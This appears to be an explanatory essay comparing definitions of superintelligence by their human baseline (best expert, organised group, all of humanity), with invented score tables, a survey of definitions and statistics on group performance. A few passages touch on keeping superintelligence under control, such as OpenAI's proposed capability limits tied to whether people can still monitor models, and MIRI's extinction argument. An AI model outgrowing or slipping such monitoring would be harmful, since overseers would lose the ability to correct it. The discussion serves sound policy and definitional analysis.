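# Best individual human or humanity as a whole: the baseline a superintelligence must exceed

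## What can an AI be compared with when it is called superhuman?

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI for "artificial superintelligence", is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, programming, planning and research. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, treats Good's machine and superintelligence as the same concept.

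"Human ability" is the vague part of that definition because it could refer to one person, an organisation or all of humanity. A radiologist reads a scan better than a tax lawyer, a hospital handles an epidemic better than any radiologist could alone, and humanity took centuries to develop the medicine the hospital practises. Good had the cleverest single person in mind. Other writers mean a large organisation or everyone alive, and an AI could surpass one of these without surpassing the next.

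Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term, means AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, but authors differ on which humans they mean. Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI in the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Minimal AGI can do the cognitive things that people typically can. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new physical theories and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence starts somewhere beyond full AGI, and Legg concedes that every definition of it he has come up with "has some sort of significant problems".

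Statistically, typical performance on a task is the median score, which half of people exceed and half fall below. Experts score higher than the median. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises a scale called Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. On this scale, an AI is competent if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert at the 90th and virtuoso at the 99th. It is superhuman only if it outperforms 100% of humans.

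A percentile means little unless the comparison group is specified. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, suggests recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a physics problem, the 99th percentile of that group is much easier to reach than the 99th percentile of physicists. Burnell and colleagues also hesitate to use the best score in the sample, because it is harder to estimate than the median. Testing twice as many people will hardly change the median but may well raise the best score.

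### Three baselines

A baseline here is the person or group whose performance the AI must exceed. Arguments about superintelligence mostly concern the top of the range of human performance and what lies above it.

The lowest of the three usual baselines is the top-expert baseline, which is the best individual human at each task. An AI that passes it outperforms a different person in each field: it writes better proofs than the best mathematician, makes better diagnoses than the best diagnostician and negotiates better than the best negotiator.

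The next baseline is the organised group, meaning the best that a large, well-coordinated body of experts could do. To exceed it, an AI has to outperform each specialist and also make up for what the specialists gain by dividing the work, checking one another and putting in far more hours than one person has. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, a group about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation.

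The humanity baseline is the best that all living people could do on the task together. It is the hardest baseline to observe because nobody has ever put eight billion people to work on one problem, so any figure for it is an extrapolation.

If everyone has the same time and tools, these baselines are nested. A group that includes the best expert can let that expert do the task alone, so its best possible result is at least as good as the expert's. Genewein and colleagues build this into their definition by letting a "collective" use either its best member or a group of whatever size works best. An AI that outperforms humanity's best possible result therefore also outperforms every organisation and expert, but one that outperforms every expert may still fall far short of humanity as a whole. Real groups often hinder their best members and so do worse than they could.

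### A world of three people

A small example with invented scores shows the gaps. Suppose the world's entire population is Ana, Ben and Chloe. Each attempts four tasks, scored out of 100, and then all three attempt the same tasks together. Two AIs also attempt the tasks.

| | Proof | Diagnosis | Program | Contract | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| Ben | 30 | 85 | 45 | 64 | 56 |
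| Chloe | 50 | 35 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Best individual on each task | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 82.5 |
| All three together | 95 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 91 |
| Earlier AI | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Later AI | 92 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 86 |

The earlier AI's average is at least ten points higher than that of anyone alive, so it is "smarter than any human" if the phrase refers to overall scores. But it isn't the best at anything. Ana writes a better proof, Ben makes a better diagnosis, and Chloe is better at both programming and contracts.

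The later AI passes the top-expert baseline because it scores higher than the best individual on all four tasks, but the three people working together still outscore it on every task. Chloe might find a gap in Ana's proof, for example, and Ana's mathematics might speed up Chloe's program. This gain from teamwork is an assumption of the example. On a task where extra people added nothing, the "together" row would equal the row above it and the later AI would win. How much cooperation adds in reality depends on how individual contributions combine, which varies a lot from task to task.

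No one person achieved every score in the row of best individual scores. Ana has the 90 but also a 30. A real top-expert baseline is also a composite, and no living person meets it. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), Anthony Aguirre writes of AI at or above top-expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks: "No human has this type of intelligence." To picture it, he suggests imagining the ten most competent people you know of as a single person.

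Definitions of AGI and superintelligence also differ, so the same system could count as well past AGI, exactly AGI or a weak superintelligence. Aguirre calls AI at the composite level "full AGI" and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human, and they think one at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the AGI bar at one well-educated adult and explicitly rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do.

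Ordinary benchmarks also use composite human baselines, sometimes without a clear label. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose leaderboard listed humans at 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains where that number came from. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and a puzzle stayed in the set if at least two of them solved at least part of it. The average participant solved 53% or less. An AI that scored 70% would therefore be well ahead of the average tester but well short of the 100% listed for humans. The gap was smaller on the earlier ARC-AGI-1, where two testers scored 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle.

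The successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player because one lucky early choice could set a mark that good reasoning alone couldn't reach. That is a sound reason, and it applies to any baseline based on one person's best performance.

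The best of a few recruits can also fall well short of the best in the world. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at designing machine-learning experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The study recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 exceeded this baseline. This is about as close as anyone comes to a working top-expert baseline, but it takes the best of only three people per task on average.

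### The other choices in a definition

Besides the baseline, a definition has to specify breadth, margin, time, cost and the tools that the humans may use. One careful example is a survey question in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so later improvements in human work don't raise the bar. Running the AI may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question doesn't specify by how much the AI must outperform the professionals or how much time each gets.

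Breadth is the share of tasks or fields in which the AI must beat the baseline. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the standard example of a system without breadth. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. The disagreement is over how many failures to allow. A 90% threshold would allow an AI to fail at one task in ten, and the whole job could depend on that task. Legg is stricter, though his baseline is lower. After an AI passed a large set of tests, he would give a team with full access to its internals a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. One such task would disqualify the AI.

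The margin is how far above the baseline the AI must perform. Yudkowsky separates "weakly superhuman", roughly better than all humans most of the time, from "strongly superhuman", better than all humans by a significant margin. He accepts optimal performance on tasks that leave no room for a margin, such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than perfect play.

The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time Opus 5.5 and the expert baseline needed to reach the same score, and found that the baseline needed 2.3 times as much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be slight or large. By this measure, the leading models' performance relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14.6 months when judged by final scores alone.

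Whether AI outperforms people can depend on how long they have to work, with longer deadlines favouring people. People wrote the reference answers for *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web-research tasks, so without a time limit human performance is close to 100% almost by construction. Five other annotators, given 12 minutes per task, about what AI agents usually take, scored much lower, at a level that agents can beat. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with past human entrants in a contest from the programming site AtCoder, on a problem where solutions can keep improving. The agents' progress flattened within a day, while the strongest humans kept improving and overtook them within days, presumably because they were still learning about the problem. One of the agents ran GPT-5.6-Sol, a generation behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the time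 it takes humans to overtake agents may have changed since. Even so, a claim that AI beats the best humans at such a task is incomplete unless it states how many hours they had.

Cost comparisons between AI and humans depend on which human costs are counted. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as Jaffe and Sherburn's experts did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of its human testers at about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and notes that most of this pays for people's time and willingness to turn up. Counting only the energy the brain uses, at electricity prices, would put the figure below a tenth of a cent. A cap like "five times the cost of human labour" is clear only because it specifies labour.

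Tools complicate the comparison. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could, in principle, match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. They therefore limit their hypothetical experts to the technology and cultural artifacts available in 2010. They also require the AI to do the same work faster, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same AI agent wrote the code for both the experts and the models. Burnell and colleagues want people to have at least the same tools as the AI. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires evaluators to disclose how much time their human participants had and what resources they could use, since poor support can produce "an artificially low baseline".

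The AI's equipment matters just as much. At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The same model scored 98.6% in a setup that preserved its internal reasoning between steps, and it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The human testers had no scratch pad, and ARC Prize calculated their baseline only from those who completed the level.

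### Why forecasts depend on the choice

A higher bar means a later date, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI arrives, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. When he asks people why their dates for AGI are so far from his own, he often finds that they are using another definition, and in some cases he agrees with them about what is going to happen.

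## Which human baseline do current definitions of superintelligence use?

Current definitions of superintelligence most often use the best individual human as the baseline. A few use what a large group of people could do together. Many others refer only to "humans" or "people". Several companies trying to build superintelligence describe its purpose without comparing it with anyone.

Some authors have also changed their wording. OpenAI has described superintelligence in several ways since 2023, two Google DeepMind researchers raised their baseline from individuals to groups, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced a specific baseline with a vague one.

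### The best individual humans

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This is a top-expert baseline, since the AI must be well ahead of the leading person in nearly every field. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The margin and breadth barely changed, but "the best human brains" became "humans", so the definition no longer specifies which humans to compare the AI against. It is still broad enough to exclude a chess program, which is Bostrom's own example. Later writers usually quote the 2014 version.

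Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates AI on a percentile scale from competent to superhuman, and the baseline for its top level is the best individual. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises that level in its briefing *AGI* as "outperforming 100% of skilled humans". Because the scale grades an AI by the percentage of people it outperforms, it ends at the single best person and has no higher level for an AI that also outperforms teams. It also gives the same grade to an AI that is slightly better than the best person at each task and one that is far better.

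Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. Under this definition, the best people could still be ahead in some fields. A Nobel Prize winner is also a slightly lower bar than the best person alive, since the many living laureates can't all be the best in their fields.

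In a March 2024 post on X, xAI founder Elon Musk predicted that AI would become smarter than any single human first, and smarter than all humans combined several years later. Fortune (2025) reported only the lower of these two baselines, the intelligence of the smartest human.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. This formal definition uses the individual human as its baseline, though they also write about machine intelligence smarter than humanity collectively.

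The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about how long after AGI the first superintelligence will arrive. An AI qualifies if it can do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that domain. This bar is lower than most because an AI only has to match the best humans, and because human productivity gains since 2021 don't raise it.

Popular and reference writing mostly uses the best individual humans as the baseline. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a system that "exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains". Reference articles from the database publisher EBSCO describe an AI whose abilities far surpass "those of the most intelligent humans".

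"The smartest human" and "the best human at each task" are different baselines. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the earlier AI exceeded the first but not the second. It had the highest average and outscored each person on at least half of the tasks, but it wasn't the best at any of them. It is much easier for an AI to be better than each person at most tasks than to be better than everyone at every task. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition and the Metaculus question both require an AI to match or beat the best person at each task, while "smarter than the smartest human" does not.

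### Groups of people

Bostrom's 2014 book also sets a much higher bar with "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system". He is willing to count companies, countries and even humankind as loosely organised cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence would have to outperform all of them. People who quote his general definition rarely mention this higher bar.

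Anthony Aguirre's definition uses a group as the baseline. The table of terms in Keep the Future Human reserves superintelligence for AI "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains, outperforming collective human expertise". The AI can exceed that baseline in generality, quality, speed or some other measure, so one that produced the same work as a thousand experts in far less time might qualify. Aguirre compares dealing with such a system to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. He doesn't specify how many humans are in the collective, which could be a research institute or everyone alive.

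Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who helped write *Levels of AGI*, have moved from an individual baseline to a group one. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein and others, requires superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. The paper sets this high bar for a practical reason. One system may consist of millions of copies, so it is hard to say where an individual AI ends and a collective begins, and a high bar avoids having to decide.

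OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, uses one baseline for quality and another for quantity. It describes AI systems that might "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The skill baseline is an expert, which is easier to exceed than the best expert. The corporate baseline concerns the amount of work, so an AI could match a firm with 300,000 employees by doing a very large amount of ordinary work, without solving any problem that the firm couldn't.

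Amodei's definition has a similar structure. Each copy of the AI has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. He also expects millions of copies to run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and summarises the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition can therefore be read as setting either an individual or a collective baseline. Whether such a country would outperform humanity depends on how well the copies' work combines, which the definition doesn't specify.

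Hardly anyone defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all of humanity together. The plainest wording is in Fortune (2024), which described superintelligence as something OpenAI had talked about as more intelligent than all humans put together. The article covered OpenAI's five-level scale of progress, whose top level is "AI that can do the work of an organization", and asked where superintelligence would fit. The description is the reporter's paraphrase, and OpenAI's own 2023 post uses a much smaller group, a corporation, as its comparison.

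### OpenAI's changing words

OpenAI's baseline has shifted in its later texts. In a January 2025 blog post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Sets Ambitious Course Toward Superintelligence* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up science "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own". "We" might mean OpenAI, scientists or humanity. Humanity is the most natural reading because science is a joint effort, but the sentence describes what the tools could achieve and doesn't define them.

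OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) uses the term superintelligence without defining it. It warns that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. It also says that existing systems could "outperform the smartest humans at some of our most challenging intellectual competitions".

Five months later, OpenAI made "the smartest humans" the baseline in its most explicit definition of superintelligence so far. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes policies for the transition to superintelligence, which the company said was already under way. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the document defines superintelligence as AI systems capable of "outperforming the smartest humans", even when those humans have AI to help them.

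OpenAI's definition requires an AI to outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI help, which is a much higher bar than outperforming them unaided. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) leaves out the part about AI help and reports only that the AI would outperform the smartest humans. An AI that writes better legal briefs than the best lawyer working alone would meet Goldman's version, but it would fail OpenAI's if the same lawyer, using an AI, caught errors that the AI makes on its own.

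The baseline also depends on which AI the humans may use. With last year's model as an assistant, they will eventually fall behind. If they can use the superintelligence itself, they can submit its answer unchanged, so it can outperform them only if they make its answer worse. Genewein and colleagues considered a similar definition, in which adding a large group of humans to the AI no longer improves the result, but decided that it was too demanding for their purposes.

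Less than three weeks after the policy paper, Altman (2026) used "superintelligence", "truly general AI" and "AGI" close together in *Our principles* without defining them. He wrote that a few companies might control superintelligence, that the goal is to give truly general AI to as many people as possible, and that the mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone. A reader could take the terms as three names for one technology or as names for three stages.

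The most recent wording, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), is the loosest. Altman and Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where "people" could mean typical adults, top experts, institutions or the whole species.

### Definitions that mention only "humans"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president and which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-known organisation arguing that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". These examples point towards a collective baseline, although "humans" on its own suggests individuals. No individual has a military capacity in the usual sense, and economies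 and scientific fields are also collective.

Elsewhere in the same document, MIRI's evidence is about individuals, but its conclusion, human extinction, is about humanity as a whole. Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year, and MIRI would not rule out AI "more capable than any human" within a year or two. MIRI connects the evidence to the conclusion by arguing that an AI that can do everything the smartest people can will also have large advantages in speed, memory and scale, and will be able to improve itself. Someone who accepts the evidence from Go can still reject the step from individuals to humanity, because an AI could beat every scientist one at a time and lose to a society that has laboratories, weapons and billions of people.

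The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually, which is the top-expert baseline, or everyone combined, which is the humanity baseline. I. J. Good's phrase "any man however clever" avoids this ambiguity because "any" refers to one person at a time.

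The definition appears in an introductory paragraph, as a description of what AI companies are trying to build, rather than in the call itself. The call asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly backs the idea. People who signed it may have had either meaning of "all humans" in mind.

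Academic papers can be just as vague. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes superintelligence as having cognitive abilities that "surpass human beings in virtually all domains" and possibly being able to set its own goals. It describes AGI as able to do almost any intellectual task "that a human can do". If "a human" means a typical person, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be small. If it means whichever person is best at each task, AGI is already close to the top-expert baseline.

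The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by three conditions. The AI can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill doesn't specify which humans the AI is compared with, and the AI only has to match them.

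The senators' ability condition for superintelligence is a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. METR, for example, reserves "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that last months. An AI could therefore meet the senators' ability condition before it met METR's definition of AGI. The bill's conditions about autonomy and self-modification narrow its scope but don't involve a comparison with people.

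### Companies that give no baseline

Microsoft, Meta and Safe Superintelligence have all put "superintelligence" in the name of a team or company. Microsoft formed its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who calls its goal "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* quotes Suleyman's description of capabilities that "work for, in service of, people and humanity". This describes whom the AI should serve but sets no human baseline for it to exceed, so ordinary software such as a spreadsheet could meet it.

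Meta renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence, but Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, gives no human baseline. It describes an AI that helps each person reach their own goals, create things and be a better friend. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, said in its June 2024 founding announcement that superintelligence was "within reach", but didn't define it.

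When companies don't state a baseline, journalists may supply one. *Scientific American* defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains, then says that Altman and Zuckerberg expect "such AI" in the coming years. Zuckerberg's letter doesn't mention that baseline.

### Which baseline is most common?

The table compares fourteen definitions, one per author or organisation, except that the two Google DeepMind papers appear separately. It leaves out companies that don't compare superintelligence with humans. "Best individual" covers both the best person at each task and the smartest person overall, because several definitions could mean either.

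| Definition | Compared with | Baseline | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* (2023), as METR summarises it | "100% of skilled humans" | Best individual | Wide range of non-physical tasks | None |
| Amodei (2024) | "a Nobel Prize winner" | Best individual | "most relevant fields" | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Any human | Best individual | Almost every problem of prediction and steering | Much more capable |
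| Metaculus question | Best humans of 2021 in each domain | Best individual | Any task humans could do | None, a tie is enough |
| OpenAI (April 2026), as reported by The Decoder | "the smartest humans", with AI help | Best individual | Not specified | None |
| Scientific American | "the best humans" | Best individual | "nearly all cognitive domains" | None |
| EBSCO | "the most intelligent humans" | Best individual | Cognitive abilities in general | "far" |
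| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Organised group | "virtually all tasks" | None on quality, but about ten times faster |
| Keep the Future Human | "collective human expertise" | Group of unspecified size | "all domains" | "far" |
| Bostrom (2014) | "humans" | Unclear | "virtually all domains of interest" | "greatly" |
| MIRI | "humans" | Unclear | "all capacities" | "substantially" |
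| Future of Life Institute | "all humans" | Unclear | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "significantly" |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | "human beings" | Unclear | "virtually all domains" | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Human cognitive performance | Unclear | Most domains or tasks | None, a match is enough |

Seven of the fourteen definitions compare superintelligence with the best individual human, two compare it with a group, and five are unclear. The individual baseline would have a larger lead if the unclear cases were settled by what the same writers say elsewhere. For example, Bostrom's 1998 definition was about the best human brains, and MIRI also writes of AI more capable than any human. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the definitions aren't independent, since magazines and reference works tend to repeat earlier ones. The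 count is still decent evidence of what people usually mean by the word, but it doesn't show which meaning is better.

The definitions differ much less in breadth than in baseline. Almost all require a system to exceed the baseline in nearly every domain. The main exceptions are those of Amodei and the two senators, which require only most domains. "Virtually all" and "essentially all" are vague, but a system that beats people only at chess or protein folding does not meet any definition in the table that specifies breadth.

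Only six of the fourteen definitions require a clear margin over humans, with words such as "far", "greatly" or "substantially", and none specifies its size. A margin can partly make up for a lower baseline. In the three-person world, the best individual scores were 90, 85, 80 and 75, and the team scored 95, 93, 90 and 86. If "greatly" meant ten points above the best individual, an AI would need 100, 95, 90 and 85. It would outscore the team on the proof and the diagnosis, tie on the program and lose by one point on the contract. "Greatly better than any individual" might be nearly as demanding as "better than everyone together", or far less demanding, depending on how large a margin "greatly" means and how much people gain from teamwork.

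### What a vague baseline lets people claim

An unclear baseline lets people announce superintelligence early. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "in some big sense", ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". His reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day, so a small new capability could do a lot of good and a small flaw a lot of harm. This describes ChatGPT's reach rather than its intelligence, since a search engine or a power grid is more powerful than any human in the same sense without being intelligent.

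The phrase "more powerful than any human" sounds like the usual definition of superintelligence, especially in a post that Altman opens by saying humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". Someone who remembers only that phrase could easily conclude that AI had already passed the individual baseline, although Altman qualified the sentence and didn't write that ChatGPT was superintelligent.

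Claims about competitions are more solid, but they can mislead in another way. OpenAI was right in November 2025 that AI could outperform the smartest humans at some contests. The following April, it used the same phrase in its definition of superintelligence, although AI had already passed that baseline in some areas. The definition, as reported, doesn't specify how broadly AI must outperform humans, so people could use it to claim that superintelligence had begun, or to deny it if they took "outperforming" to mean at nearly everything.

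Small changes in wording can also lower the bar unnoticed. Amodei's powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he wrote of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", and *Fortune* later reported his belief that AI would beat humans "in almost everything". If "almost all humans" means 99.9% of them, about eight million people could still be better than the AI at any given thing, including every leading expert. "Humans", with no qualifier, could mean the typical person.

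Speakers can change the baseline within a single argument. They might promise results that would take all of humanity decades, such as ending most diseases, but give a timetable for AI that beats individual experts. Critics of AI can make the same jump when they argue from a machine that beats the best Go player to one that beats the human race. The change doesn't by itself make either argument wrong, but each must explain how AI that outperforms any individual would come to outperform humanity as a whole.

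Ambiguity about the baseline helps campaigners, because people who fear AI that outsmarts the best scientists can sign the same statement as people who fear only AI that outsmarts civilisation. A precise threshold would probably have lost some of them. But the ambiguity would make a ban harder to enforce. If a ban covered AI that outperforms "all humans", a developer whose system beats every individual could argue that it doesn't yet beat humanity as a whole, and a regulator could reply that the ban already applies.

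Press coverage can lower the threshold further. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described the Statement as a call to halt AI systems "more intelligent than humans". This leaves out the Statement's "all", "significantly" and "essentially all cognitive tasks". If "humans" means typical adults, the ban described in the article would cover much weaker systems than the ban the signatories endorsed.

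Some AI safety writers have proposed a new term, "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that far outstrips humanity as a whole. They believe people might be able to control AI that merely beats each individual, but not the stronger kind. Others object that "superintelligence" already had the stronger meaning, and that companies are diluting it to advertise systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Bostrom's 1998 definition only partly supports this objection. It requires a large margin and great breadth, but its baseline is the best human brains, not humanity as a whole.

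This ambiguity matters for OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want the leading AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They don't say where the first limit should be, and they leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. An AI well above the best individual may still be well below humanity as a whole, so a limit set somewhat above people could forbid or permit such a system, depending on which baseline the agreement uses.

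The limits may also loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. If better AI tools count as making people more able, each new generation of AI raises the baseline, and with it the limit, for the next. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a brief commentary named after OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't supply the missing human baseline. To use it to measure how far a model is from people, somebody would have to decide which human performance a given score corresponds to.

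Downes's criticism is less convincing for the first threshold, which OpenAI wants to tie to whether people can still monitor what the models do. People could lose that ability whether or not the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner or a large company. The threshold still requires choosing which humans do the monitoring, because a lone reviewer will lose track of a model's work long before a large team with its own AI tools does.

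## How does the ability of many people add up?

Humanity may be far ahead of its best individual at one task and no better at another, depending on how people's contributions combine. Everyone with a shovel can help a town move a hill of sand, but if the town has to name the capital of Mongolia, one person who knows the answer is as useful as a thousand. An AI that beat the best resident at both tasks would also beat the town at naming capitals, but it might still move sand much more slowly than the whole town.

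The psychologist Ivan Steiner drew up the standard classification of group tasks. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), he argued that a group's achievement depends on the nature of its task as well as on its members' abilities, motivation and coordination. His later scheme sorts tasks by how individual performances combine:

- In an additive task, such as shovelling sand, the result is the sum of what everyone does.
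- In a compensatory task, such as guessing the weight of an ox, the result is the average of everyone's judgements, so one person's error can offset another's.
- In a disjunctive task, such as answering a quiz question, the group has to choose one member's answer, so it can do as well as its best member.
- In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, everyone has to succeed and the slowest climber sets the pace.

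Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, distinguish a group's potential from its actual performance. The potential is what the members would achieve if they worked separately and somebody combined their work perfectly. In their example, four people who can each pull 100 kilograms alone pull 105 kilograms together. The group outperforms any one member but falls almost three-quarters short of its potential of 400 kilograms. The potential is the natural starting point for the humanity baseline.

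### When only the best contribution counts

On a purely disjunctive task, humanity's potential equals the top expert's performance, because nobody else's answer improves on the top expert's. An AI that passes the top-expert baseline on such a task therefore also passes the humanity baseline.

The size of a population still affects how good its best member is likely to be. Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation (SD) measures distance from the average: about two-thirds of people are within one SD of it, and only about one in 740 is more than three SDs above it. If N people come at random from this distribution, the best of them will on average be this far above the average person:

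| People | Expected best, in SDs above average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

The figures for 10, 100 and 10,000 people come from the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The figure for 1,000 uses an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), and the figure for eight billion uses a formula for large samples from *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018).

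The best of eight billion people is only twice as far above the average as the best of a thousand, even though the population is eight million times larger. The bell curve thins out so quickly that each extra SD requires a larger increase in population than the one before. In a population of N people, the expected best is at most √(2 ln N) SDs above the average. This limit grows so slowly that doubling the world's population would add only about a tenth of an SD.

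This result assumes that ability follows a bell curve. Some abilities may be closer to a log-normal distribution, in which differences multiply, so that a few people are tens or hundreds of times as productive as the typical person. In a simulation from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 10,000 draws from a standard log-normal distribution is about 50 times the median. For eight billion draws, the figure would be roughly 600. Population size matters much more here than under a bell curve, although the person at the top is still one individual.

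Real record-holders can also be further ahead of the runner-up than a standard curve predicts. Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, reached 122, more than three years older than the runner-up. A simulation on the same web page, which applies a common model of mortality to ten billion people, produces a gap that large in only about 0.02% of runs. Calment may have been a fluke, or the model may be wrong about extreme old age. Estimates of the best human performance at a cognitive task may be wrong in the same way if they rely on a curve fitted to ordinary people.

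The page also explains why the top-expert baseline has to be a composite of different people. The best person at one ability is rarely the best at another, even when the two are closely related. Among a million people, it is nearly impossible for one person to be the best at both, even if the correlation between the abilities is 0.95 (at 1, they would always rise and fall together). In a group of about 190, the correlation would have to be about 0.92 for there to be a 50% chance that the same person is best at both.

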